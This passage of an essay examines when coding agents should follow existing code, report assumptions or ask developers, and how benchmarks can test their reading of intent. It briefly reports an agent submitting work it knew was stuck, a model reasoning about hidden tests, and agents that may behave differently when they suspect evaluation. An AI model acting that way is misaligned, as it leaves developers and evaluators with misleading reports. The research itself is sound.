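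*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on the hardest ones, so researchers can't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

Simulated users also make mistakes. In SWE-Clar, a supervising model checked each of the simulated client's 4,418 replies and sent 561 back for revision. Just over half of those, about 7% of all replies, contained an error. The supervisor corrected most of these errors before the coding agent saw them, whereas a real client's replies would not be checked this way. In *PersonaCUABench*, 9% of the simulated user's answers conflicted with the task. Runs with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for other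 runs that included questions.

The results are much more trustworthy for comparing agents that face the same simulated user than for estimating how much asking would help at work, because the experiments leave out the delay and annoyance that a real question can cause. Any rule for deciding whether a question is worth asking needs to account for both.

### How often agents ask in practice

Findings from real use seem to conflict on how often agents ask for clarification. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, about 69% of them from Claude Code, that open-source developers had agreed to share, and found that agents "rarely stop to ask users for clarification". But Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers 500,000 Claude Code sessions, found that the agent asks for clarification more often than users interrupt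 it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Both can be true, because users rarely interrupt either. They interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns in SWE-chat and in about 5% to 9% in Anthropic's data, depending on their experience. An agent could ask questions somewhat more often than users interrupt and still work through most turns without asking. The two datasets also have different users, and Anthropic's ends in early 2026, while SWE-chat continues to September.

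When Anthropic had Claude classify why Claude Code stopped, 35% of the stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather test results or other diagnostic information, and only 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The choices between approaches probably include many decisions that the request had left open. Anthropic warns that some of the questions may have been unnecessary and that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

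Developers often have to correct the agent after it has acted. In SWE-chat, they pushed back in 45.7% of turns, for example by correcting the agent or reporting that something had failed. Baumann and colleagues don't separate misunderstandings from ordinary bugs, so this isn't the rate at which agents misread intent. Anthropic's figures are a little more direct evidence of missing information. The most common reason for interrupting Claude Code, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and the agent could presumably have asked for at least some of that context.

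## When to follow the code and when to ask

Once an agent has guessed what the developer wants, it can proceed silently, proceed and report the assumption, or stop and ask. In the task API, it could return numeric IDs without comment, return them and add "I kept the IDs as numbers, like the other task endpoints", or ask which format to use before writing any code.

Whether an agent should follow the code or ask depends on how likely its guess is to be right and how much of the developer's time a mistake would take. Let $p$ be the probability that the guess matches what the developer wants, and suppose the outcomes take the following amounts of the developer's time, in minutes. The numbers are illustrative, not measured.

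- A silent mistake costs 60 minutes, because the developer has to trace a failure in some client program back to the new endpoint.
- A reported mistake costs 10, because the developer sees the note and asks for a correction.
- The note itself costs 1, whether the guess was right or wrong.
- A question costs 5, and the agent then makes the right choice.

| Option | Expected cost | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.8$ | $p=0.99$ |
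|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed silently | $60(1-p)$ | 30 | 12 | 0.6 |
| Proceed and report | $10(1-p)+1$ | 6 | 3 | 1.1 |
| Ask | $5$ | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Proceeding silently and reporting have the same expected loss when $50(1-p)=1$, or $p=0.98$. Reporting and asking have the same expected loss when $10(1-p)=4$, or $p=0.6$. So the agent should proceed silently when $p$ is above 0.98, report when it is between 0.6 and 0.98, and ask when it is below 0.6.

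Reporting a guess is the best choice over a wide range of $p$, the probability that the guess is right, because a one-minute note saves 50 minutes whenever the guess is wrong. If the agent could only stay silent or ask, it should ask whenever $p$ is below about 0.92. Stating the guess in the final reply can therefore replace many of these questions.

This only works if the developer reads the sentence. If developers miss half of these notes, a reported mistake takes up 35 minutes on average, and asking becomes the least time-consuming option up to about $p=0.89$. The very fast, unreviewed merges that Russo found suggest unread notes could be common.

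### What moves the thresholds

Suppose the developer also wants to convert the IDs already stored in a live database, and the agent can run the conversion itself. A mistake might now waste 600 minutes, and a note written afterwards won't bring back lost data. Asking then takes the least time on average until $p$ passes $1-5/600$, or about 0.992. The agent can often avoid the problem by making the step reversible, for example by writing the conversion script and leaving the developer to run it.

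A question delays the work longer when the developer is away. In this example, a guess about the new endpoint can waste at most 11 minutes if the agent reports it, so asking is never worthwhile if it would cause a longer delay. An agent working overnight should pick an ID format, note the choice and carry on, but leave the database conversion until morning.

Looking at the tests or the commit history requires almost nothing from the developer. Suppose it takes half a minute, settles the matter half the time and otherwise reveals nothing. At $p=0.7$, reporting a guess immediately takes an expected 4 minutes, while looking first takes $0.5+0.5\times4=2.5$. With these numbers, looking first is worthwhile when $p$ is below about 0.983, which includes every case where the agent would otherwise report or ask. It also halves the number of questions.

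The example assumes that the developer can answer, but Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that developers often can't answer questions about a program's internal state. Suppose an unanswerable question still takes five minutes and leaves the agent guessing. A question with a 40% chance of an answer would then save at most $0.4\times11$, or 4.4 minutes, which is less than the five minutes it takes. Even when the agent's guess is certain to be wrong, the chance of an answer has to be above $5/11$, or about 45%, for the question to be worth asking. Developers can presumably answer a question about ID formats more often than that, so this is mainly a reason to choose questions carefully.

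Asking a question can save time over several sessions if somebody records the answer in the instruction file. At $p=0.8$, a reported guess takes 3 minutes each time the decision comes up, while a question takes 5 minutes once. By the second time, guessing has taken 6 minutes in total, one more than asking.

Some evidence also suggests that people settle requirements early. Li and colleagues studied when requirements missing from the initial request came up in conversations between freelancers and clients on Upwork. In conversations that contained such requirements, an average of 69.2% of them appeared in the first quarter of the recorded period. The timestamps don't show when the freelancers began coding, but the pattern fits asking several questions together near the start, when changing the plan wastes the least work.

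### Estimating the chance of being right

Existing code shows what developers did before, while $p$ concerns what the developer wants now. Several signs help the agent judge how well past choices predict what the developer wants.

Agreement among examples should raise $p$, but only to the extent that the examples are independent. Suppose the agent starts out thinking the team is equally likely to want numbers or strings, and that a handler written from scratch is four times as likely to use numbers if the team wants numbers than if it wants strings. Three independently written handlers that all use numbers multiply the odds by $4^3=64$, giving $p=64/65$, or about 0.985. If a developer wrote one handler and copied it twice, the three count as one and $p$ is only 0.8. With the original costs, the agent should proceed silently at 0.985 and report its assumption at 0.8.

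Even independent examples can all go out of date together. If there is a 5% chance that the team has since decided to move to strings, no number of old handlers can raise $p$ above 0.95. The commit history may help. If the newest handlers use strings and the older ones use numbers, the newest are probably the better guide.

Agents should usually give more weight to examples near the edit, especially for choices that callers can see, such as the ID format. For error handling, they should probably give more weight to agreement across the whole project than the agents Zhu and colleagues tested did.

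A stated reason should raise $p$ if the agent can confirm that it still applies, as with the comment about the browser client. The reason also limits the rule, because it explains why IDs sent to the browser should be strings but not why IDs in an internal log should be.

A conflict between cues should lower $p$, even if the agent clearly favours one of them. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code usually followed the outdated file even though it reported the conflict, so noticing a conflict doesn't necessarily make an agent more cautious. Xu and Wu recommend that makers of agent software write system prompts that give existing code precedence, but this would give the wrong answer in a planned migration. A better default is probably to check which source changed last, then report the conflict or ask if the history doesn't resolve it.

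A function's name can contradict its behaviour. If `public_id_string` returns a number, the function is poor evidence for either format until the agent checks its callers. If they compare the result with integers, the name is probably outdated.

### Why the model's own confidence is a poor guide

The blog post *Clarification Budgets* (tianpan.co, 2026) argues that simply telling an agent to ask whenever it is unsure produces inconsistent behaviour, because the model lacks the facts that should govern the decision, such as the negative consequences of asking. The post recommends putting those facts in a set of rules around the model. Rules about negative consequences would be fairly easy to write. For example, a team could require approval for any change to the live database.

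The estimate of $p$ is harder to fix. One way to measure a model's confidence is to run it several times and count how often it makes the same choice. With no handlers to copy, the agents that Zhu and colleagues tested made the same choices in nearly every run. By that measure they were almost certain, but their agreement reflected the models' habits, and nothing in the project showed which ID format the developer wanted.

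A misleading cue can also distort both the answer and the model's confidence in it. A model that takes a wrong function name at face value has no reason to doubt the conclusion it draws from that name. Even accurate doubt doesn't help if the agent doesn't act on it. In experiments by Trinh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

For these reasons, the agent should probably base its estimate on things others can check, such as how many independent examples agree and whether any instruction contradicts them.

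### What Anthropic and OpenAI prescribe

Anthropic trains Claude with a document that describes how the company wants it to behave. That document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), says that Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For instance, someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed.

The constitution also covers "background desiderata", the unstated standards that a response should meet. Its example is that a user probably wants Claude to keep to the programming language they are already using. Users might not mention such standards even if asked about their goals, so an open question such as "Any other requirements?" may miss them, while a specific one such as "Should these be numbers, like in the other endpoints, or strings?" would get an answer.

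If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. If Claude treated old conventions the same way, this would rule out most of the rewrites that Codex CLI made in Xu and Wu's experiment. Askell and colleagues want Claude to ask when there is "genuine ambiguity", but they also list asking more than necessary on simple agentic tasks as a fault. They don't define either threshold, which fits their general preference for judgment over fixed rules.

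OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) says the model should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and should search files and other available sources before asking. It should usually attempt the task unless a mistake would be too serious or the request is too unclear. If a question is trivial, the model may do better to state an assumption that the user can correct.

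In one example, a developer wants Python code translated into JavaScript and wants only code in the reply. The request doesn't specify whether the JavaScript will run in a browser or outside one, in Node.js. The recommended approach is to assume Node.js and state this in a comment at the top of the code. This lets an agent report an assumption even when it can't add an explanation outside the code.

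The *Model Spec* also ranks answers to factual questions from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. The illustrative time losses follow the same order, at 0, 1, 5, 11 and 60 minutes, if "no answer" is replaced with asking a question.

Under the *Model Spec*, tool output normally has no authority, but a request to implement a feature implies that the agent should follow instructions in AGENTS.md, README files and relevant code comments. The agent should follow these instructions when they are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask about them when they may be intended but could have serious side effects. In other unclear cases, it should make its best guess and "loudly call out the assumption and uncertainty in the final answer".

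The advice on clarifying questions is only a guideline, which developers and users can override. The rule about limiting side effects, especially irreversible ones, has the highest level of authority, so they can't override it. A team can tell an agent to stop asking about ID formats, but the agent would still have to be careful with the live database.

The prompt that OpenAI recommends for its Codex models favours acting over asking more strongly. The version in *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide to a model from early 2026, tells the agent to follow the project's existing patterns, helpers and naming, and "if you must diverge, state why". The agent should make reasonable assumptions and not end its turn with questions "unless truly blocked", but it must stop and ask if it notices unexpected changes that it didn't make.

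An unclear ID format would hardly ever block an agent, so under this prompt it would nearly always guess. In the example, guessing adds little time if the agent reports the guess. At $p=0.5$, reporting takes 6 minutes and asking takes 5, but guessing silently takes 30. The prompt includes an instruction to explain the change but no explicit instruction to list the assumptions behind it, and that omission could matter more than the reluctance to ask. OpenAI developed the prompt partly by testing it for "bias for action", and notes that "in actual usage more clarification may be desirable".

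Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to Claude Code for developers, warns that Claude "can't read your mind" and recommends pointing it to examples of the pattern to follow. This takes little effort and raises $p$, because the developer chooses the precedent. For a larger feature, the guide suggests having Claude interview the developer and write a specification first. It also recommends planning before coding when the approach is uncertain, but not when the developer could describe the change in one sentence.

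Claude Code also saves a checkpoint with every prompt, so a developer can easily undo a bad guess. But checkpoints cover only changes made with Claude's file-editing tools, so they wouldn't reverse a database conversion run from the command line. Because instructions in CLAUDE.md are only advisory, the guide recommends hooks for actions that need a firm limit. Hooks are scripts that run automatically and can, for example, block changes to a particular folder.

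Both companies warn against asking for approval too often. Anthropic's guide says that after the tenth request, people are just clicking through, and the *Model Spec* warns that needless confirmations can teach users to approve everything. Answering a question without reading it still takes the developer's time, and the answer is recorded as approval even though the developer never considered the request.

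### The case for deferring and the case for asking

Following the existing code can be right even when its convention isn't the best one. If every handler follows it, client programs need to handle only one format, and a developer who has read one handler can understand the next. If the team later changes the convention, handlers that all work the same way are easier to convert than a mixture.

The existing code may also reflect a decision whose reason nobody wrote down. The repair step in Tiktoken's encoder, for example, might look like clutter without its explanatory comment. An agent often can't tell a pointless habit from a fix for a problem it hasn't seen, and keeping a pointless habit usually does less harm than removing a necessary fix.

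But deferring also preserves mistakes. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, agents copied insecure patterns that they could often identify as flaws when reviewing their own work. The number of examples should hardly matter here, because a repeated flaw is good evidence of how the team writes code but very poor evidence that the team wants the flaw. If ten handlers fail to check the size of their input, which could let an attacker read past the end of a block of memory, the agent should still add the check to its own code and explain the difference.

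Copying also makes a convention look better supported than it is. If an agent models a new handler on three existing numeric ones, the next agent finds four, although nobody has made a new decision. As agents write more of a project's code, agreement between its files becomes weaker evidence of what any person wanted.

An agent can ask the developer for information that isn't in the repository, such as a plan to change the ID format next month. The question can also alert the developer to a decision they hadn't noticed. But an agent that has just read the code may know more about it than the developer does, and the answer may be no better than the agent's own guess. If the developer would only reply "do whatever the other handlers do", the question wastes their time.

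A question is most useful when the agent can't predict the answer and the possible answers lead to programs that behave differently. For example, the ID format meets both conditions if AGENTS.md requires string IDs, every handler returns numeric ones, and the repository's history doesn't show which is current. The agent can make the question quick to answer by describing the conflict and recommending one of the two formats.

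## How to test an agent's reading of intent

A test that accepts both ID formats doesn't show how well an agent inferred which one the developer wanted. If the test accepts only string IDs, an agent may fail because it misread the repository or because the repository didn't indicate which format to use.

### Testing for what the request left out

In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) tried to measure how often code passes its tests but isn't what the developer wanted. They took 49 problems from HumanEval+, a public collection of short Python exercises, wrote a complete description of each, and then removed some of the requirements. A visible test covers the remaining requirements, and up to three hidden tests cover the removed ones. The model saw the shortened description and the visible test, and wrote five solutions.

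For each problem, the intent violation rate is

$$\text{IVR} = \frac{\text{solutions that pass the visible test but fail a hidden one}}{\text{solutions that pass the visible test}}$$

Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the visible tests 94.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 passed them 92.7% of the time. Averaged over problems, the violation rate was 54.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63.5% for GPT-4.1. The difference between the models could easily be due to chance.

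On nearly every problem, either 0% or 100% of the solutions that passed the visible test also passed the hidden one. One problem, with its description shortened, was to return the unique elements of a list, and the hidden test required them in ascending order. Every solution that passed the visible test failed the hidden one, for both models. Another problem was to return the prime factors of a number, with the same hidden requirement. Every solution met it, because the usual method finds the factors in ascending order anyway. So a model can satisfy a hidden requirement without inferring what the developer wanted.

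A more serious problem is that the measure can penalize an agent for missing a rule it had no way to infer. One exercise asks for a function that swaps upper and lower case, but returns the string reversed if it contains no letters. The researchers removed the rule about reversing from the description, and all five of Sonnet's solutions returned `1234` unchanged instead of `4321`. Nothing in the shortened description or the visible test hints at the rule, and there is no surrounding code, so even an excellent programmer would have failed without asking, which the experiment didn't allow.

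HumanEval+ is public, so a model that did reverse the string would probably have remembered the original exercise, and the measure would count that memory as good judgment. The two violation rates are therefore weak evidence about how well the models infer intent. They are better evidence that tests can miss an important omission in a request.

### Tests that require an unstated name

A benchmark can also reject code that the developer would have accepted. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks.

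In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required an implementation detail that the description didn't specify. One issue requested that pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show type hints in its diagrams. The original fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. An agent that produces the right diagrams but gives its function a different name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features the description didn't mention. One description covered a single bug in a function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.

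The audit covered only tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) examined all 500 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu had two language models read each task's description and tests and decide whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both models judged the tests too strict in 23% of the tasks, and in 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. When they had a model loosen the strict tests in SWE-bench Verified, 61% of 2,186 previously failed fixes passed. Some of those fixes may still be wrong, because looser tests also let bad fixes through. When they forced a loosening of tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of failed fixes passed.

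In one of their examples, an agent would fail the test by following precedent. A date widget in Django crashed when someone entered an enormous year, and the issue was only about the crash. The widget already returns what the user typed for other invalid dates, but the test requires the string `0-0-0`, which appears nowhere in the issue.

A strict test can still be fair if the project's existing code settles the detail it requires, because it then checks whether the agent read that code. Aggarwal and Hu asked their judges to mark each requirement as settled by the description, settled by convention or existing code, or open. But the judges couldn't see the repository, so they will sometimes have marked a requirement open when the project's conventions settled it. For this reason, OpenAI let the investigating agents read the repository and run its tests in *Separating signal from noise in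 coding evaluations*, its July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark.

*TestJack* (2026) uses a riskier rule, which classes a requirement as ambiguous if the description doesn't state it and most models that pass the official tests skip it. By that rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark have an incomplete description. However, if most of these models overlook the same convention, the rule would class it as ambiguous even when the repository makes it clear.

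*SWE-sweep* (2026) shows that good tests are possible. Its tests had to accept any reasonable fix, and could require specific wording in an error message only if that wording was part of the repository's contract. Four reviewers checked 50 of the resulting bugs, and a majority approved the tests for all of them.

### Tasks the repository settles and tasks it doesn't

A test of intent needs to record where the agent was supposed to find the answer. In a *settled* task, the repository contains enough evidence to determine what the developer wants, so the agent should read that evidence and do the work. In an *open* task, only the developer can supply the answer, so the agent should ask, or at least report its guess.

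Both kinds are common in practice. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examined 100 sessions from the SWE-chat collection. In 56% of them, the first request left out something that later proved necessary. Developers then added useful requirements, 52% of which the agent could have inferred from the project.

The researchers then built a benchmark, TiGanEval, from settled tasks only. In their running example, a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that timed-out payments have usually gone through, so a simple retry charges the customer twice. The simulated user doesn't know this, so asking won't help, but an agent can work it out by reading the logs.

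Each of the 64 tasks has five requirements. The researchers also ran every model with all five written down, because a model can fail through poor coding even when it knows what is required. With the full description, the eight strongest models met all the requirements in 61% to 83% of tasks. Their scores fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when they had to infer the missing parts. Liu, Liu and colleagues also read 100 failed attempts and found that 72 involved mishandled evidence. In 21 of them, the agent had run a program whose output showed the problem but never fixed it.

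HiL-Bench, from Trinh and colleagues, has only open tasks, so it can't show whether an agent avoids unnecessary questions when a task is settled. Open tasks are still needed to reveal whether an agent asks too little. *iPrefBench* (2026) includes both kinds, for agents that operate phone apps. Agents can infer some missing details from the user's history, but the user has to supply the others. The best agent asked about only 44.3% of the details it couldn't infer, and between 60% and 77% of the agents' questions were necessary. Adding a separate stage for questions made agents ask about more of the missing details, but also increased the share of unnecessary questions.

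### A test design, step by step

A similar test for coding agents could combine these ideas with the controlled changes from the renaming and precedent experiments, again using the task API as the example.

Before running any agent, the researchers write a **hidden brief**, which the agent never sees. It records what the developer wants, why, and what the developer would answer if asked. For example, it might specify that task IDs must be strings because the browser client compares them strictly.

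**It helps to test the agent on a settled and an open version of the same code.** In the settled version, every task handler returns IDs as strings, and the client code, which is in the same repository, compares IDs with strings. In the open version, some handlers return strings and others return numbers, both kinds are equally old, and the client code is outside the repository.

The open version needs two briefs, one for strings and one for numbers, each used in half of the runs. Everything the agent can see is the same under both. Suppose it chooses strings with probability $q$ when it doesn't ask. It then matches the string brief with probability $q$ and the number brief with probability $1-q$, and the average is

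$$\frac{q + (1-q)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

whatever its habits are. An agent that does much better than half without asking has found a clue that the researchers left in by mistake.

**Change the cues.** The researchers then alter one cue at a time and keep the request the same:

| Cue | Versions | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the function that formats IDs | accurate, neutral, misleading | Does the agent check what the function does? |
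| Task handlers | match the brief, mixed, contradict it | How readily does it copy them? |
| Written rule | none, current, stale | Does it check whether the rule still holds? |
| Cost of a mistake | new endpoint, conversion of live data | Does it ask more when a mistake costs more? |

Some of these changes turn a settled task into an open one. If a rule requires strings but every handler returns numbers, the task stays settled only if something else, such as the commit history, shows whether the rule or the handlers are current. Otherwise, the task is open and needs two briefs.

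Unlike in the other rows, the right ID format stays the same in the last row and only the right behaviour changes. With the illustrative penalties used earlier, an agent that is 80% sure should report its assumption about the endpoint but ask before converting the database. If it asks equally often in both cases, it isn't taking the consequences of a wrong guess into account.

Testing every combination of cues would take $3\times3\times3\times2=54$ versions, or 810 runs per agent at 15 runs each, for a single decision. Changing one cue at a time from a starting version takes only eight versions and 120 runs, but it misses combinations such as a misleading name beside a stale rule. The researchers should therefore add the few conflicts they care most about.

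**Whoever plays the developer should give only answers prepared in advance from the brief.** In HiL-Bench, a language model matches each question to a list of known gaps and returns a prepared answer, or "irrelevant question" if nothing matches. This is less natural than a simulated user who chats, but it can't reveal more than the agent asked about.

The researchers should also run each task with the complete brief in the request, as Liu, Liu and colleagues did, and with no way for the agent to ask questions. Comparing runs in which the agent chose to ask with runs in which it didn't is a poor substitute, because agents ask more on hard tasks. When runs of the same task were compared in *PersonaCUABench*, those with a question scored higher for four models and lower for five.

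### Four separate scores

The test should produce four results for each run:

- **Function.** Does the code pass hidden tests that accept either format?
- **Choice.** Which format does the code use, and does it match the brief? Zhu and colleagues had a program inspect the code, and gave code that used both options or neither its own category instead of forcing it into one.
- **Question.** Did the agent ask about this decision before acting on it? A question about something else doesn't count, and neither does one that the request already answered.
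- **Assumption.** If the agent guessed, could the developer tell from its final reply?

The last of these is easy to score too generously, because a reply may mention the ID format without making clear that the agent chose it. A stricter method is to show a reader only the reply and ask what the agent assumed. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, asking readers about the state of agents' work on 37 coding tasks. Readers with the full record could answer 92.7% of the questions, compared with 52.0% for those with only the agents' reports.

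Suppose the task is open and the brief requires strings. Four runs could go like this:

| What the agent does | Function | Choice | Question | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks, then returns strings | pass | right | yes | none needed |
| Returns strings without comment | pass | right | no | not reported |
| Returns numbers and reports the guess | pass | wrong | no | reported |
| Returns numbers without comment | pass | wrong | no | not reported |

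If a test accepts both formats, all four runs get the same score. If it accepts only strings, an agent that guessed right by luck gets full credit, and a wrong guess that the developer can correct in a minute scores the same as one that will break the client next week.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent attempts 100 settled tasks and 100 open ones, each with one decision. It asks about that decision in 10 of the settled tasks and 40 of the open ones.

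Suppose an agent asks 50 questions, 40 of which are needed, on a set of tasks that calls for 100. Its precision is 80% (40 of 50), its recall is 40% (40 of 100), and its combined Ask-F1 score is about 53%. This agent asks good questions but far too few. GPT-5.5 showed a more extreme version of this pattern in *CONTRA*, with 59% precision and 15% recall.

The precision depends on the mix of tasks. With 900 settled tasks and 100 open ones, the same agent would ask 90 unnecessary questions and 40 necessary ones, and its precision would fall to 31% with no change in its behaviour. The even split roughly matches the 52% that Liu, Liu and colleagues found, but they counted only requirements that developers had to add later. Ordinary requests also leave many small decisions that agents get right and nobody mentions, so settled decisions are probably more common in real work. It is therefore better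 to publish the rates of asking on settled tasks (10%) and open tasks (40%) along with the precision.

None of these figures takes account of what the agent did in the other 60 open tasks. If it guessed, it was wrong in about 30 of them. Assume that it got all the settled tasks right, and use the earlier illustrative costs of 5 minutes for a question, 60 for a silent mistake, 1 for a note and 10 for a reported mistake:

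| Behaviour | Developer's time, in minutes |
|---|---|
| Asks 50 questions, guesses silently in the rest | $50\times5+30\times60=2{,}050$ |
| Asks about everything | $200\times5=1{,}000$ |
| Asks 50 questions, reports its guesses in the 60 open tasks | $50\times5+60\times1+30\times10=610$ |
| Asks about exactly the 100 open tasks | $100\times5=500$ |

The agents in the first and third rows ask the same questions and write the same code, so a benchmark that scored only questions and code would rank them as equal. But reporting the guesses saves the developer 24 hours over the 200 tasks.

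### How many runs are enough

When an agent does something in 0 of 15 runs, it is tempting to conclude that it never does it. But if its true rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no cases in $n$ runs is $(1-r)^n$. The usual 95% interval includes every rate for which that chance is at least 2.5%, so the highest rate it allows is

$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

For $n=15$, this is about 22%. An agent that asks about the ID format in one run out of five could still produce 15 runs without a question. Ruling out rates above 5% takes 72 runs with no cases, and ruling out rates above 1% takes 368.

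The rates in the worked example are also rough estimates, because the samples are small. With 40 questions in 100 open tasks, the true rate could be from about 30% to 50%. The 80% precision is based on only 50 questions, so the true precision could be from about 67% to 90%.

Running the same task more times doesn't solve this if the agent nearly always does the same thing. In *DevIntent*, Sonnet wrote 231 solutions that passed the visible test. If these had been independent, the margin of error would have been about 6 points either way. But for almost every problem, Sonnet's solutions all had the same result, so five solutions gave little more information than one. Haing and colleagues calculated an interval of 40.4% to 68.1%, about what one independent solution to each of the 47 problems that counted towards Sonnet's rate would give.

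Researchers who want to know how an agent behaves in general should therefore use most of their runs on different decisions in different repositories. Repeating a run is worthwhile when they are studying one particular change, as Zhu and colleagues were when they moved an example from one handler to another.

### Checking the test itself

The tests are often wrong at first. In *DevIntent*, 11 of the 49 problems initially failed the researchers' own checks. In some, the visible test already required something that only the hidden tests should have covered. To check the tests for the task API, researchers can write one correct endpoint with numeric IDs and one with string IDs, then confirm that both pass the functional tests and that the inspection program labels each correctly.

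Tests can also be too weak. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a Django task to remove a model's default ordering from grouped queries. One patch passed all the required tests but damaged queries in which the developer had set the ordering explicitly.

Altered repositories also need to be checked. Chen, Yang and colleagues kept a reordered or rewritten version only if the tests that had passed before still passed and the bug was still there. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their 14 transformations wherever they could in three projects, and about 43,000 tests gave the same results as before. These results are good evidence that the program still works the same way, within the limits of what the tests cover. They don't show whether a misleading name has made the developer's intent unclear, so a human reader needs to judge that.

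An agent should be unable to solve the open tasks reliably without asking, but able to solve them once it has the answers. Trinh and colleagues required their reference models to pass a task at most 5% of the time without asking, and at least one model to come close to 90% with all the information. If there are only two possible answers, the corresponding limit for agents that don't ask is about 50%, as calculated above.

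### Who decides what the developer wanted

One person defined the intent in *DevIntent*. Haing and colleagues acknowledge this and say their benchmark encodes one reasonable interpretation of each problem. Whether one person is enough depends on the type of task.

For an open task, a brief from one developer is enough. It records a preference, such as using strings, and others don't have to agree that this is the best choice because the agent is supposed to ask about it.

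When researchers call a task settled, they are claiming that a competent reader of the repository would conclude that the developer wants strings. The person who planted the evidence is badly placed to judge that, so it is better to give the repository and the request, without the brief, to several developers who know the language and have each decide independently what the developer wants. For TiGanEval, human experts reviewed whether the evidence for each requirement pointed to only one behaviour.

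Reviewers will sometimes disagree. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, human engineers judged 34.1% of the tasks broken, while the process that used investigating agents flagged 27.4%. If seven of ten developers choose strings, the task is only partly settled, and labeling it either settled or open would lose information. The 70% can serve as a rough estimate of $p$, the chance that a guess is right. Researchers could then check whether an agent asks more often as agreement among developers falls.

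### Memorised repositories

An agent that remembers a project can appear to have inferred something it recalled. OpenAI found an example in a Django task whose tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly when Django had added it. Someone who saw only the model's code would have thought it had inferred the developer's intent.

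Renaming a famous project reduces this problem, but a private or newly written repository avoids most of it. Half of the repositories should also follow the common convention and half the less common one, so that an agent that relies on what most projects do will get the second half wrong.

Aggarwal and Hu suggest that future work also ask a model for the required detail with and without the repository. If the model produces `edit_only` from the issue alone, it probably remembered the name. If it can do so only after reading the code, it more likely inferred the name.

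### Agents that suspect a test

In the same Django task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." A model that expects hidden tests has a reason to guess what a grader will check instead of what a developer wants. It might also avoid asking questions because it infers that nobody is there to answer, or ask more because the situation looks like a test of whether it asks questions.

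Some giveaways that a task is a test are easy to remove. Researchers can build the altered code into the project's history from the start, so that it doesn't arrive in one suspicious commit that an agent might revert. They can also let the agent ask questions through the harness's ordinary question tool, such as the one in Claude Code, instead of adding one for the experiment.

Researchers should also search the transcripts for remarks about being tested and report those runs separately. If the agent asks in 40% of open tasks overall but in only 15% of the runs without such remarks, the lower figure may be closer to how often it asks in real use. That figure is still uncertain, because signs of a test can affect the agent's behaviour even when the transcript doesn't mention them.

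Researchers could also make the test realistic by using recorded sessions. They would take a real request, restore the repository to its state at the time, and use what the developer asked for later as the hidden brief. The request would then contain the gaps that developers actually leave, but some later messages reflect a change of mind rather than something the developer wanted from the start.
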